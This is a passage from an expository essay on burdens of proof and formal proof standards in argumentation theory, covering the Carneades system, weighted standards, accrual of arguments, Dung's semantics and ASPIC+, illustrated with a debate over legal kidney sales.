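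Hahn and Oaksford accuse argumentation theorists of a "hasty transference" of burdens from law to ordinary conversation. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the two share an underlying structure, and borrows an example from Wigmore. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and another opposes it. The first man has the burden because the investor will keep the money unless persuaded. This is a good example of a burden outside court, but the investor has a decision to make and could lose money by getting it wrong, so it doesn't show that people have a burden when nothing depends on the outcome.

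Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, think someone can bear a burden of proof even when accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one would be equally bad. They call a burden prudential if one mistake would be worse than the other, and evidential if it depends only on the prior probability of the claim. Most astronomers think it extremely unlikely that aliens have travelled to Earth, so someone who reports an alien spaceship has an evidential burden. If the prior probability were one in a million, a sighting a thousand times as probable with a spaceship as without one would raise it to only about one in a thousand.

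Pigliucci and Boudry take the prior from the consensus of relevant experts, because if each person used their own, a believer in alien visits could put the burden on the sceptics. Expert consensus works for some premises of the kidney argument. Transplant doctors know roughly how many patients die waiting, and economists can estimate how payment would affect the number of donors.

It is less clear who the experts on the moral conclusion would be. Moral philosophers have studied the question, but they disagree. Believers in alien visits might call themselves the experts on UFOs, and Pigliucci and Boudry answer that these believers haven't convinced the rest of the scientific community of their expertise. Moral philosophy has no comparable community that both sides of the kidney dispute would trust to say who the experts are. Without one, the two readers have only their own priors. If one starts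 at 20% and the other at 80%, each will think the other has the burden.

### Form, belief and consequences

*Burden of Proof in Philosophy* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) considers whether philosophers can learn from law how to assign burdens of proof. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that philosophers need rules for assigning these burdens to resolve many classic issues, but that rules based on form, degree of belief or consequences do not help. Versions of all three kinds of rule have problems with the kidney argument.

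A rule based on wording might place the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim. The model's position is that the law should permit sales, and its opponents think the law should forbid them. Both claims are worded positively, but either can be reworded as a negative, since permitting something means not forbidding it. Pigliucci and Boudry reject the rule for a similar reason, and add that people who deny that the Nazis used Zyklon B in concentration camps have the burden even though their claim is negative.

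The philosopher William Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues cite, places the burden of proof on anyone who says that something is necessarily true. An opponent of kidney sales who said that no possible market in kidneys could be fair would then have the burden, but could avoid it by saying only that no actual market is fair. A third version places the burden on whoever wants to change the law. This at least gives a clear answer, but in a country that already allowed kidney sales, the burden would fall on those who opposed them, although the moral arguments would be much the same.

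A rule based on degree of belief might give the burden to whichever view seems less likely to be true. Two readers on opposite sides of a debate would each judge this by their own priors and give the burden to the other's view. They could agree on who had the burden if they used the majority's belief instead. But a majority can be wrong about morality, and may not have thought much about it. In a society where most people accepted slavery, this rule would have required slavery's opponents, but not its defenders, to prove their case.

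Under a rule based on consequences, the burden might go to the side whose mistake would do more harm. This works for the ladder because everyone agrees that a fall is worse than a blocked gutter. A supporter of kidney sales could say that a patient's death is likewise worse than anything likely to happen to a seller. Koplin and Selgelid find this argument too simple because several lesser considerations may add up to a strong case. The readers would also have to settle which mistake is worse, and after that they might no longer need the rule.

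Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that without a workable rule for who bears the burden of proof, it is hard to see how to resolve many of the most important philosophical issues. This may be too pessimistic, since people don't need a burden of proof if the reasons on one side are clearly stronger. If the reasons are closely balanced, someone who only wants to know the answer can suspend judgment, so the lack of a rule matters most to people who have to act before they know the answer.

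### Choosing a burden by agreement

Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, explains why people can't always choose the burden that makes mistakes least likely. He distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the probabilities, from ignorance, where one can't. Suppose a woman leaves everything to one of her two sons, and after her death one of them reads the will and burns it. The will probably favoured his brother, so a court that rules for the brother is probably right. But if a company routinely shreds files that would have shown whether it broke antitrust law, nobody can say what they contained, so wherever the court puts the burden, it can't know how likely it is to make a mistake.

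Assuming all the possibilities are equally likely doesn't help much, because the result depends on how one divides them. If the best kidney policy must be either a ban or a market, the ban gets a probability of one half. If an open market and a state-run market count as separate possibilities, the ban gets only a third.

The court still has to decide the case, so Solum suggests that it consider fairness or incentives. It could give the company the burden to discourage others from destroying evidence. A legislature could reason similarly about kidney sales. It might give the burden to defenders of the ban, because the ban prevents anyone from learning how a legal market would treat sellers. Or it might give the burden to supporters of sales, because even a trial of legal sales would expose people to the harms in dispute. Neither choice follows from a general rule about moral debate, but the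 legislature can explain the purpose of its choice, and others can criticise it.

The failure of these rules suggests that no burden rule holds for moral debate in general, but people can still adopt one for a particular purpose. The debating teams in Auckland accept a rule about rebuttal because it suits a contest of skill, though it would be a poor guide to truth. Evaluators, the people or AI models that judge arguments, could also agree on a rule.

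For example, a panel that wanted to know whether the AI model's argument should convince an undecided reader could give the model the burden of proof and let critics win just by raising enough doubt. A panel that wanted to know whether any known objection was strong enough to justify the ban by itself could give the burden to the objectors. The model might fail before the first panel and the objectors before the second. These results would be compatible, and neither would show whether the law should permit kidney sales. Each panel would do best to agree on its rule before reading the arguments, so that members who already favoured one side couldn't choose the rule that helped it.

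## How the Carneades system tests whether a claim is proved

Panel members who agree on a rule for judging the kidney argument may still apply it differently. Carneades is a mathematical model of argument that turns applying a rule into a calculation. Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon began developing the model, and open-source programs based on it, in 2006. The model is named after an ancient Greek sceptic who emphasised plausible reasoning. The user enters the arguments for and against a claim and chooses a proof standard, and the program works out whether the claim meets it. Gordon and colleagues call a claim that meets the standard acceptable. They intend acceptability to model whether a proof is sufficient, so their 2007 version is a direct attempt to define when premises are enough.

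### Drawing the argument

An argument in the 2007 version has a conclusion, a set of premises and a direction, pro or con. The program joins the arguments into a graph, with one kind of node for statements and another for arguments. Lines run from the premises to the argument and from the argument to its conclusion, which may also be a premise of another argument. A statement and its denial share a node, so an argument for banning kidney sales is automatically an argument against permitting them.

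Premises that need each other belong to the same argument. The fact that patients die waiting for kidneys does little to support paid donation unless payment would also attract new donors, so both premises go into one argument from lives saved. The donor's freedom supports the conclusion even without those premises, so it goes into a separate argument.

Carneades has three types of premise, which differ in who has to support them. Whoever makes the argument must always support its ordinary premises. An assumption holds without support until someone questions it. An exception defeats the argument, but only if someone establishes it. For instance, the argument from lives saved might have the assumption that kidneys from paid donors work as well as others, and the exception that payment puts off too many unpaid donors. In the scheme for argument from expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues treat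 the expert's credibility as an assumption and the expert's unreliability as an exception.

Anyone who diagrams the kidney argument has to decide whether to treat the AI model's remark about poverty as a rebuttal, which is a con argument against permission, or as an undercutter, which is an exception to the argument from freedom.

### When a premise holds

Whether a premise holds also depends on how far the discussion has progressed. A statement is "stated" once someone uses it in an argument, and "questioned" once someone challenges it. It becomes "accepted" or "rejected" when someone decides the matter, for example when one side concedes the point or a judge rules on it.

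| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Questioned | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Holds |

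The last column looks backwards because an exception "holds", and lets the argument through, when nobody has shown that the exceptional situation exists.

*Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs* (Gordon, 2007) gives two arguments about whether Richard Nixon was a dove. The first concludes that he was, because he was a Quaker and Quakers are doves. The second concludes that he was not, because he was a Republican and Republicans are hawks. The participants accept every premise except that Republicans are hawks, which has only been stated. Because this is an ordinary premise with no support, the second argument fails, and Nixon counts as a dove. If the participants accepted that premise too, the result would depend on which argument was better.

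### The standards of 2007

To test a claim, the program looks up its proof standard and finds the arguments for and against it. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. Some of these may depend on whether their own statements are acceptable, so the program tests each of those statements against its own standard, and continues until it reaches statements that have no arguments. The 2007 version defines three standards:

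- A claim meets the scintilla of evidence standard if it has at least one defensible pro argument.
- It meets the best argument standard if it has a defensible pro argument with priority over every defensible con argument.
- It meets the dialectical validity standard if it has at least one defensible pro argument and no defensible con argument.

Each standard in the list is stricter than the one before. "Priority" means the user's ranking of the arguments, which may be incomplete. A claim meets the best argument standard only if the user ranks at least one pro argument above the strongest objection, so a tie is not enough.

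All three standards also require some support for a claim, which amounts to a burden of proof. In *An Overview of the Carneades Argumentation Support System*, Gordon contrasts this with the mainstream models of argument in computer science, in which a proposition is acceptable if nobody has attacked it. He observes that in most real discussions, a claim is not acceptable until someone has argued for it.

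Gordon and colleagues prove that the test always gives a definite answer. They also prove that a claim and its denial cannot both be acceptable under the best argument or dialectical validity standard. Both can be acceptable under the scintilla standard, since each side may have a defensible argument. This would be a fault in a standard for final decisions, but it suits the burden of production.

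Gordon applied the test to *Commonwealth v. Umilian*, a Massachusetts murder case from 1901 that Wigmore had used to illustrate his method of charting evidence. Gordon ranked each argument as strong or weak and used the best argument standard throughout. One line of evidence failed because an argument against one of its premises was as strong as the best argument for that premise. The charge still passed the test because the statement that this evidence supported had two other arguments for it, both stronger than the only argument against it.

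### Weights and thresholds

A ranking doesn't show how much better one argument is than another, so it can't distinguish clear and convincing evidence from a bare preponderance. Gordon and colleagues said they did not claim that their standards adequately modelled the legal ones, and left that task for later research. In a 2009 chapter, *Proof Burdens and Standards*, Gordon and Walton replaced the ranking with weights and defined the legal standards.

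The weights come from an audience, which the model defines as a set of statements that the audience assumes and a function that gives each argument a number from 0 to 1. An argument is applicable if the audience assumes or finds acceptable all of its premises and none of its exceptions. Let *P* be the weight of the strongest applicable pro argument and *C* the weight of the strongest applicable con argument, or zero if there is none. The standards are then as follows:

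- Scintilla of evidence requires at least one applicable pro argument.
- Preponderance of the evidence requires at least one applicable pro argument, and *P* > *C*.
- Clear and convincing evidence requires a preponderance, and also *P* > α and *P* − *C* > β.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires clear and convincing evidence, and also *C* < γ.

Someone has to choose the numerical thresholds α, β and γ. The best pro argument must have a strength of at least α and lead the best con argument by at least β, and no remaining con argument may be stronger than γ.

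Suppose a panel judging the kidney argument chooses α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. For permission, it assigns a weight of 0.7 to the argument from lives saved and 0.4 to the argument from freedom. Against permission, it assigns 0.5 to the argument from exploitation and 0.1 to a minor objection about the cost of supervising a market. The case for permission meets the preponderance standard because 0.7 is greater than 0.5. It does not meet the clear and convincing standard because its lead of 0.2 is less than β.

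Now suppose the argument from exploitation has an exception for laws that guarantee sellers a fair price and lifelong medical care, and someone shows that the proposed law guarantees both. That argument is no longer applicable, so the objection about cost becomes the strongest one left.

| | Before the exception | After the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest pro argument | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Strongest con argument | 0.5 | 0.1 |
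| Lead | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Met | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Not met | Met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Not met | Met |

Someone who interpreted the remark about poverty as an undercutter would get the results in the right-hand column from the start. The argument from freedom would drop out and there would be no separate argument from exploitation, leaving 0.7 against 0.1. Two readers with the same weights and thresholds could therefore disagree about whether the case was clear and convincing only because they interpreted one remark differently.

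The limit γ matters when the lead is large enough but the strongest con argument still weighs too much. If that argument weighed 0.3, the lead would be 0.4 and the case would be clear and convincing, but not beyond reasonable doubt.

If there are no con arguments, "clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond reasonable doubt" give the same result. A single pro argument weighing 0.61 would then prove a claim beyond reasonable doubt. This doesn't fit criminal trials well, because a prosecutor with a weak case can lose even if the defence offers no evidence. It also conflicts with a survey by Seltzer and colleagues, in which judges set proof beyond reasonable doubt well above clear and convincing evidence. The problem arises because both standards use the same minimum weight, α, and a higher minimum for proof beyond reasonable doubt would solve it.

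### Why the weights are not added up

Preponderance and the stricter standards compare only the strongest argument on each side, so removing the argument from freedom would change no result in the table. They also don't add weights together. A dozen arguments weighing 0.5 each would still lose to one weighing 0.7. Koplin and Selgelid's complaint that Radcliffe Richards never adds the objections together therefore also applies to Carneades.

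Carneades does not add weights because arguments often overlap, so a sum could count the same support twice. Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Considering Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, accept this difficulty but object that Carneades fails to capture how separate reasons can build on one another. Walton and Gordon (2017), who helped design the system, call this pattern extremely familiar and describe cumulative arguments in which each additional premise strengthens the conclusion.

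Selinger and Koszowy suggest conditions for a better way of combining two pro arguments. The combined weight should be greater than either weight alone, but should stay at the maximum if one of the arguments has the maximum weight. It should also rise if either weight rises. One formula that works for weights between 0 and 1 is *x* + *y* − *xy*. The arguments from lives saved and freedom would then have a combined weight of 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.82. This exceeds the weight of the argument from exploitation by 0.32, just enough to make the original case clear and convincing. If the two arguments overlapped, 0.82 would be too high, so Selinger and Koszowy treat such sums as an upper limit for overlapping arguments.

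Prakken argues in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* that another reason sometimes makes a case weaker, which even an upper limit assumes never happens. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may find warm rain less unpleasant than either alone, or even enjoy it. Agreement between two witnesses makes their story less credible if they belong to a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when they are lying. Similarly, kindness and a small fee might each move someone to donate a kidney, but the fee might spoil the pleasure of giving. Prakken's first principle of combination is therefore that the whole can be weaker than its parts, so no general formula can calculate the strength of the whole from the strengths of the parts.

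His second principle is that reasons which have been combined no longer count separately. Suppose the runner decides that not having run for two days outweighs the combination of heat and rain. It would then make no sense for him to stay home because of the rain alone, since that would ignore the heat. The third principle is that flawed reasons are left out of the combination. If one of the witnesses turns out to be unable to testify reliably, the jury should disregard that witness before weighing the others.

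Carneades follows the third principle, since only applicable arguments count. But comparing the strongest arguments can't by itself represent a combination that is weaker than its parts, because a new pro argument can never lower *P*. The user can work around this by entering the combination as an argument with its own weight, and adding exceptions that switch off the separate arguments when both reasons are present. This soon becomes laborious, because three reasons have four combinations of two or more, and ten reasons have 1,013. A program could generate the combinations, as Prakken notes, but someone would still have to judge the strength of each one.

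Prakken's own method tests each reason separately, then combines those that survive. In one of his examples, Andy, Bob, Carl and Derek testify that something happened, and Emily and Fanny testify that it did not. Andy and Derek had conferred, and Fanny had lied as a witness before, which leaves Bob and Carl on one side and Emily on the other. The method doesn't determine whether Emily's testimony outweighs theirs. Prakken (2019) later proposed another model in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* to overcome weaknesses in the existing ones.

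### Moving the burden of persuasion

Changing the type of a premise changes who has to prove it. In the murder trial that Prakken and Sartor follow, killing and malice are ordinary premises of the prosecution's argument, and self-defence is in effect an exception. Gordon and colleagues begin with the scintilla standard for every statement, so the testimony about the knife is enough to make self-defence acceptable and defeat the prosecution's argument. The prosecution then has the burden of persuading the jury that the killing was not self-defence.

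Gordon and Walton's 2009 version represents this by replacing the exception with an ordinary premise, that the accused did not act in self-defence. Suppose the strongest arguments for and against self-defence both weigh 0.5, and the standard is preponderance. Neither self-defence nor its denial would be acceptable, so the argument for murder would succeed if self-defence were an exception but fail if its denial were an ordinary premise. The type of premise therefore determines which side loses when the arguments are equally strong. How much stronger the prosecution's argument must be depends on the proof standard attached to the premise.

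The 2007 version keeps the exception but changes its standard, so that self-defence is acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. This has the same effect, because the argument for murder then succeeds only if the denial of self-defence meets the best argument standard. But in a civil case, the defendant would lose on self-defence if neither side's best argument had priority. Gordon and colleagues show how much such differences can matter with the example of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder by a criminal jury but lost a later civil case about the same killings.

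Either change has to wait until the accused has offered some evidence. If it were made earlier, the altered 2007 standard would make self-defence acceptable even if nobody had argued for it, and the 2009 method would require the prosecution to disprove every possible defence in advance. Carneades has no rules about when to make the change. It evaluates the arguments at a given moment, and a separate procedure regulates who may do what and when.

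The result of the kidney argument can also depend on who has to prove a single premise. Suppose the evidence about whether payment would put off too many unpaid donors is evenly balanced. If the claim that it would is an exception to the argument from lives saved, the critics have to prove it. They have failed to, so the argument still counts and permission wins on a preponderance by 0.7 to 0.5. If the AI model instead has to prove that payment would not put off too many unpaid donors, it has failed to, so the argument no longer counts and permission loses by 0.4 to 0.5.

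### What happens to doubts about the premises

Once a premise has met its standard, Carneades treats it as fully established. An argument for kidney sales might need five premises: that payment would attract new donors, that they would understand the risks, that their kidneys would work well, that regulators could keep out illegal brokers and that unpaid donation would continue. Suppose the premises are independent and each is 60% likely to be true. An audience that accepts whatever is more likely than not will accept all five, and the argument will keep its full weight, even though the probability that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

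Selinger and Koszowy conclude that sufficiency in Carneades is "not restrictive enough" for arguments with several uncertain premises. Carneades tests each premise separately, as some courts do with the elements of a claim, and both face this problem. The problem also arises in chains of arguments. If a statement passes by 0.51 to 0.50 and then serves as a premise in an argument weighing 0.9, that argument still weighs 0.9.

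Doubts can also disappear when a claim fails. Suppose a strong objection to kidney sales depends on the claim that most sellers would regret selling, and the evidence on that claim is evenly balanced. The claim fails, so the objection counts for nothing, even if it would have outweighed everything else. Gordon and colleagues defend this kind of result by arguing that whoever relied on the claim had the burden of proving it and did not. That is a good answer for a court, which has to settle each issue. It is less convincing for a reader deciding whether to worry about regret, since an even chance that most sellers would regret selling seems worth worrying about.

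Selinger and Koszowy would give each premise a degree of acceptability between 0 and 1, but combining these degrees requires knowing how the premises depend on one another. If five premises, each 60% likely, were the same claim in different words, they would be 60% likely to be true together, and multiplying would wrongly give 8%. As Selinger and Koszowy acknowledge, Carneades avoids this difficulty by not using degrees. A user can make the premises more likely to be true together by setting a stricter standard for them than for the conclusion. Five independent premises that were each 95% likely would be about 77% likely to be true together.

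Grabmair, Gordon and Walton add probabilities in a different way in *Probabilistic Semantics for the Carneades Argument Model Using Bayesian Networks*. In their example, a farmer is accused of burning down his brother's farm, and the parties dispute whether he had a motive. The pro argument, which weighs 0.6, is that the brother once stole a sheep from the farmer and that revenge is a plausible motive. The con argument, which weighs 0.4, is that the farmer would have been loyal to his brother. If the jury is certain to accept the premises, the motive is established. But if there is an 80% chance that the jury will accept the theft and a 60% chance that it will accept revenge as a plausible motive, the probability that the pro argument is applicable is 0.48. The probability that the claimant fails to establish a motive is therefore 0.52.

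The defence lawyer can use the model to compare strategies. Lowering to 40% the chance that the jury accepts revenge as plausible would raise the probability of success to 0.68, while persuading the jury that loyalty outweighs revenge would raise it to 0.79. Grabmair and colleagues stress that these are probabilities that an audience will accept the claim, not that the claim is true. They would help someone trying to persuade a particular panel to accept kidney sales, but they wouldn't show whether the panel should be persuaded.

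### Circular arguments and the 2016 version

The 2007 version doesn't allow circular graphs, because the test might never end on one. This seldom matters when two arguments simply reach opposite conclusions, since they can be drawn as pro and con arguments about the same statement. Excluding arguments that support themselves also does no harm, as when someone argues that sales are fair because sellers consent freely, and that sellers consent freely because sales are fair. But exceptions can form a circle in a sensible discussion. If a surgeon testifies that an economist is unreliable, and the economist says the same about the surgeon, each testimony supports an exception to the other. Gordon and colleagues left such cases for future work.

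*Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) presents the model behind version 4 of the software, which allows claims to depend on each other in a circle. Every statement starts as undecided, and the program labels statements "in" or "out" step by step until nothing changes. The surgeon's claim and the economist's claim each depend on a label that the other has not yet received, so both remain undecided. The method relies on the property that, roughly, starting with more labels never produces fewer. Gordon and Walton conjectured this property but had not proved it.

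They also simplified the model. It now has only one type of premise, and separate arguments called undercutters replace exceptions. Con arguments have become arguments for other options, and an issue can have more than two options. A legislature could compare a ban, an open market and a scheme that only repays donors' lost wages, without treating the weakness of one as proof of another. An option meets the preponderance standard if one of its arguments outweighs every argument for the other options. At most one option may meet a standard, which rules out the scintilla standard, because an option needs only some support to meet it and several options can have that.

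The 2016 version calculates the weights of arguments instead of having the user enter them. Each argumentation scheme has a weighing function, which can take many features of a case into account. In Gordon and Walton's example of choosing between a Porsche and a Volvo, the function adds up the proven properties of a car according to how much each one matters. An argument for a car can gain weight when one of its premises fails, for example if the premise is that the car is moderately safe and the car turns out to be very safe.

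A weighing function for the kidney argument could therefore add the value of freedom to the value of lives saved. Gordon and Walton think their model satisfies Prakken's three principles, though they had not proved this either. But the function needs a number for how much each factor matters, whether the factors are price, speed and safety or freedom, lives and exploitation. Gordon and Walton require only that the weights stay between 0 and 1 and that an undercut argument weigh zero. They leave to future work further rules about what makes a weighing function reasonable.

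### Who chooses the numbers and standards

None of these versions supplies values for the weights or for α, β and γ. Gordon wrote that the 2007 version gives no method for ranking arguments and that users are assumed to be able to rank them. He imagined a jury debating how to order the evidence while the software displayed the consequences of each proposal. A panel could debate the thresholds in the same way. If it lowered β from 0.3 to 0.15, the original case for kidney sales would meet the clear and convincing standard, and the definitions provide no basis for choosing between the two values.

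The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Selinger and Koszowy point out that they are not probabilities. An argument weighing 0 gives its conclusion no support, while one weighing 0.5 gives some support but doesn't make the conclusion as likely as not. The percentages that judges give for legal standards therefore can't simply be copied into α. Preponderance depends only on the order of the weights, but clear and convincing evidence also depends on the distance between them. If the panel kept lives saved at 0.7 and changed exploitation to 0.35 and freedom to 0.3, their order would stay the same, but the lead would now be 0.35 and the case would be clear and convincing. A panel that can rank the arguments but can't say how far apart they are has no good reason to prefer one result to the other.

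Someone also has to choose the standard, and Gordon holds that the choice depends on the issue, the type of dialogue and the risk of error. Selinger and Koszowy think that letting users pick a standard from a menu is too liberal, and doubt that standards assigned on the basis of Anglo-American law could be used to judge French people's arguments about their cooking. They suggest that the definition of an audience include a rule for choosing standards. But people can also argue about that rule, and Selinger and Koszowy ask which standard should apply to those arguments. Krabbe found the same regress in arguments about the rules of a discussion.

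Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown the model to be adequate. They thought this would require experiments with realistic cases, because formal methods alone can't show it. Gordon later described Carneades as work in progress and expected that testing it with users might lead to changes.

Selinger and Koszowy also object on philosophical grounds to letting each audience set its own weights. They compare this to making logic depend on society, and would prefer audiences to differ only in what they assume to be true. Their view is easier to accept for the surgeon's testimony than for the kidney argument as a whole. The two readers of that argument already accept the same premises. If they also agree on the standard and who has the burden, and have drawn the argument the same way, then on this view at least one of them must be weighing it wrongly.

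## Other formal models of proof standards

In Carneades, the user decides how strong each argument is. An earlier model by Kathleen Freeman and Arthur Farley bases an argument's strength on the kind of rule it uses and the direction in which it uses the rule. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Argumentation and Standards of Proof* (2007), the model has three kinds of rule. The premises of a sufficient rule guarantee its conclusion, those of a default rule usually lead to it, and those of an evidential rule give some reason to believe it. Reasoning forwards from premises to conclusion produces a valid argument with a sufficient rule, a strong one with a default rule and a credible one with an evidential rule. Most other uses of a rule, such as reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, produce a weak argument.

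If many people say in a survey that they would sell a kidney, that is a credible argument that payment would attract donors. It is a weak argument to infer that payment must have attracted donors because that would explain why the waiting list got shorter during a trial of payment.

In Freeman and Farley's model, an undefeated argument meets the scintilla of evidence standard even if it is weak, and it meets the preponderance standard if it also outweighs the other side's arguments. The three stricter standards require every argument on the other side to be defeated. They also require a credible pro argument for dialectical validity, a strong one for proof beyond reasonable doubt and a valid one for proof beyond doubt. This avoids a problem in Carneades, where an unopposed argument that is clear and convincing also proves its conclusion beyond reasonable doubt. But Freeman and Farley's grades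 measure how reliably premises lead to a conclusion, and a moral reason can be weighty in another way. For example, the law should usually permit what saves lives and usually forbid what exploits the poor, so the main arguments for and against kidney sales would both count as strong.

Zeno, a model from 1997, lets people argue about which reasons are stronger. In *The Zeno Argumentation Framework*, Gordon treats a preference between arguments as a position that people can support or oppose like any other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a New York case from 1805, in which Post was hunting a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post had chased the fox but never possessed it. People can argue separately about whether the lack of possession outweighs the chase, with the clarity of the law on one side and the usefulness of hunting on the other. They can then argue about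 whether clarity outweighs usefulness, and so on until they stop questioning the preferences.

Each issue in Zeno can have its own standard. Two of the standards are for choosing between options. "No better alternative" requires that no other option be preferable, and "best choice" requires the option to be preferable to all the others. If nobody has ranked the reasons for an open kidney market against those for repaying donors' lost wages, both policies could meet the first standard, but neither could meet the second. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think these two standards concern people's purposes and values, and so don't belong on the same scale as standards for proving facts.

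### One test for the whole debate

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of argumentation that represents a debate as a graph. The graph shows which arguments attack which, but not their content or strength. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. An admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it. The grounded set is a more cautious choice. It is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding any that those already in the set defend, and repeating this until no more can be added.

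Suppose a man accused of a crime says he was at home, but a neighbour says she saw him leave. One witness says the neighbour was in another city at the time, and another says she was asleep. The two witnesses contradict each other, but either would discredit the neighbour. The two preferred sets, one for each witness, both contain the man's alibi. The grounded set is empty because every argument has an attacker.

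Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest treating these tests as proof standards. An argument is established beyond doubt if it is in the grounded set, beyond reasonable doubt if it is in every preferred set, and by a scintilla of evidence if it is in at least one preferred set. The alibi therefore holds beyond reasonable doubt, while each witness's story is supported by only a scintilla of evidence. No test corresponds to preponderance of the evidence, because the graph doesn't show which witness is more credible. The chosen test also applies to the whole debate, whereas Carneades can set a different standard for each claim.

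To fill the gap, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a second level, at which people argue about which side of a conflict to believe. They adapt an English case from 1844 in which Hitchens took fish that Young had nearly enclosed in his net. In their version, Young says the fish couldn't escape, Hitchens says the net was breaking, and the net is no longer available. There is a case for believing Young, because a professional fisherman would presumably maintain his nets and Hitchens has an interest in the outcome, but someone could still believe Hitchens. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such a choice arguable, and think it would be enough for a civil case but perhaps not for a criminal one. They use the same method for disputes about values, where the audience's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed.

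### Answering each attack separately

An argument fails all of Dung's tests if no single consistent set can defend it against every attack. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl argue in *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) that this requirement can be too demanding when the attacks contradict one another. In their example, Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leaving the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr Green says he saw her leaving by the east exit. Mrs White says Mustard was in the lounge with her and Professor Plum. Plum says Green was in the study with him and Mrs White.

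Scarlett can answer Mustard's accusation with Mrs White's testimony and Green's with Plum's, but she can't consistently use both testimonies. No admissible set contains her denial, so on Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scale it doesn't have even a scintilla of support. Yet no opponent could consistently use both accusations either. Andrews and colleagues call a position tenable if its defender can answer every consistent line of attack, with a different answer for each if necessary.

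Tenability has three versions. Static tenability covers a single exchange, in which the defender needs a consistent reply to whatever the opponent says. In the other two versions, the debate continues and neither side can take back what it has said. Ordinary tenability requires both sides to defend their own arguments, while strong tenability lets the opponent leave arguments undefended, which makes the defender's task harder. All three are at least as lenient as Dung's admissibility requirement, since every admissible set meets them.

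Andrews and colleagues intend tenability to model whether a position is plausible, not whether someone has proved it. They don't intend it to encode legal proof standards. Tenability suits a party like Scarlett, who doesn't have the burden of persuasion and needs only to maintain a doubt. It would suit a prosecutor less well, because one who answered each objection with a different account of the crime wouldn't have proved any of those accounts.

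### A margin of victory

Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, build the proof standard into the rule for when one argument defeats another. Their 2011 model uses ASPIC+, a framework that constructs arguments from premises and rules, determines which arguments defeat others, and then applies one of Dung's tests to them. An argument is justified if it passes, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible otherwise.

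In ASPIC+, an argument ordinarily defeats one with the opposite conclusion unless it is weaker. Prakken and Sartor instead require the side with the burden of persuasion to win by a margin. Any lead is enough for a preponderance, but in their illustration of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the lead must be more than 0.8. If the prosecution's argument against self-defence weighs 0.95 and the argument for it weighs 0.05, the prosecution wins the issue. At 0.7 to 0.3, each argument defeats the other, both are defensible and the conviction is not justified. At 0.4 to 0.6, the accused wins the issue outright, because only the prosecution needs the large margin. Prakken and Sartor use these numbers only as shorthand for judgements such as "very much stronger".

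They also distinguish two burdens of persuasion. A default burden belongs to the party making the main claim and extends to whatever that claim depends on. An inverted burden is one the law explicitly places on the other party. In Italian malpractice cases, for instance, the patient claims compensation, but the doctor must prove there was no negligence. A party that fails to meet a default burden leaves its claim unproved, but if it fails to meet an inverted burden, the court must accept the opposite claim.

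Prakken and Sartor think Carneades handles self-defence badly. Once the user has replaced the exception for self-defence with a premise that the killing was not in self-defence, the prosecution needs an argument for that premise. If the prosecution shows only that the sole defence witness was lying, it removes the argument for self-defence but provides no argument against it, so the premise has no support and the case for murder fails. In Prakken and Sartor's model, the prosecution only needs to defeat the witness's testimony.

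They didn't work out formally how a burden on one claim extends to the claims that support or attack it. The user can assign these burdens by hand in a small case, but a large one would require many such decisions.

### Carneades as a graph of attacks

In *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, van Gijzel and Prakken (2012) prove that Dung's theory can faithfully represent the 2009 version of Carneades. Gordon and colleagues had said in 2007 that the theory couldn't represent Carneades faithfully. Van Gijzel and Prakken divide every Carneades argument into two steps. The first goes from the premises to the claim that the argument is applicable, and the second goes from that claim to the conclusion. Exceptions attack the first step. An applicable con argument attacks the second if it is strong enough to stop the pro argument from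 meeting the conclusion's proof standard.

For example, a con argument with a weight of 0.5 doesn't attack the second step of a pro argument with a weight of 0.7 under the preponderance standard, but it does under a clear and convincing standard that requires a lead of more than 0.3. The translation turns a proof standard into a list of attacks, and each claim keeps its own standard.

The translated version accepts the same claims as the original. Its graph has no cycles, so all of Dung's tests give the same result, and changing the test as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do would make no difference. The translation also extends Carneades to circular arguments. If someone can afford to visit Greece only if they don't visit Italy, and Italy only if they don't visit Greece, a cautious test accepts neither trip, while a permissive test accepts each trip in a different set.

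Van Gijzel and Prakken acknowledge that the translation may be too faithful to Carneades, because a claim and its denial can still both meet the scintilla standard. Making all contradictory conclusions attack each other would prevent this, but the translation would then no longer match Carneades.

### Standards as kinds of provability

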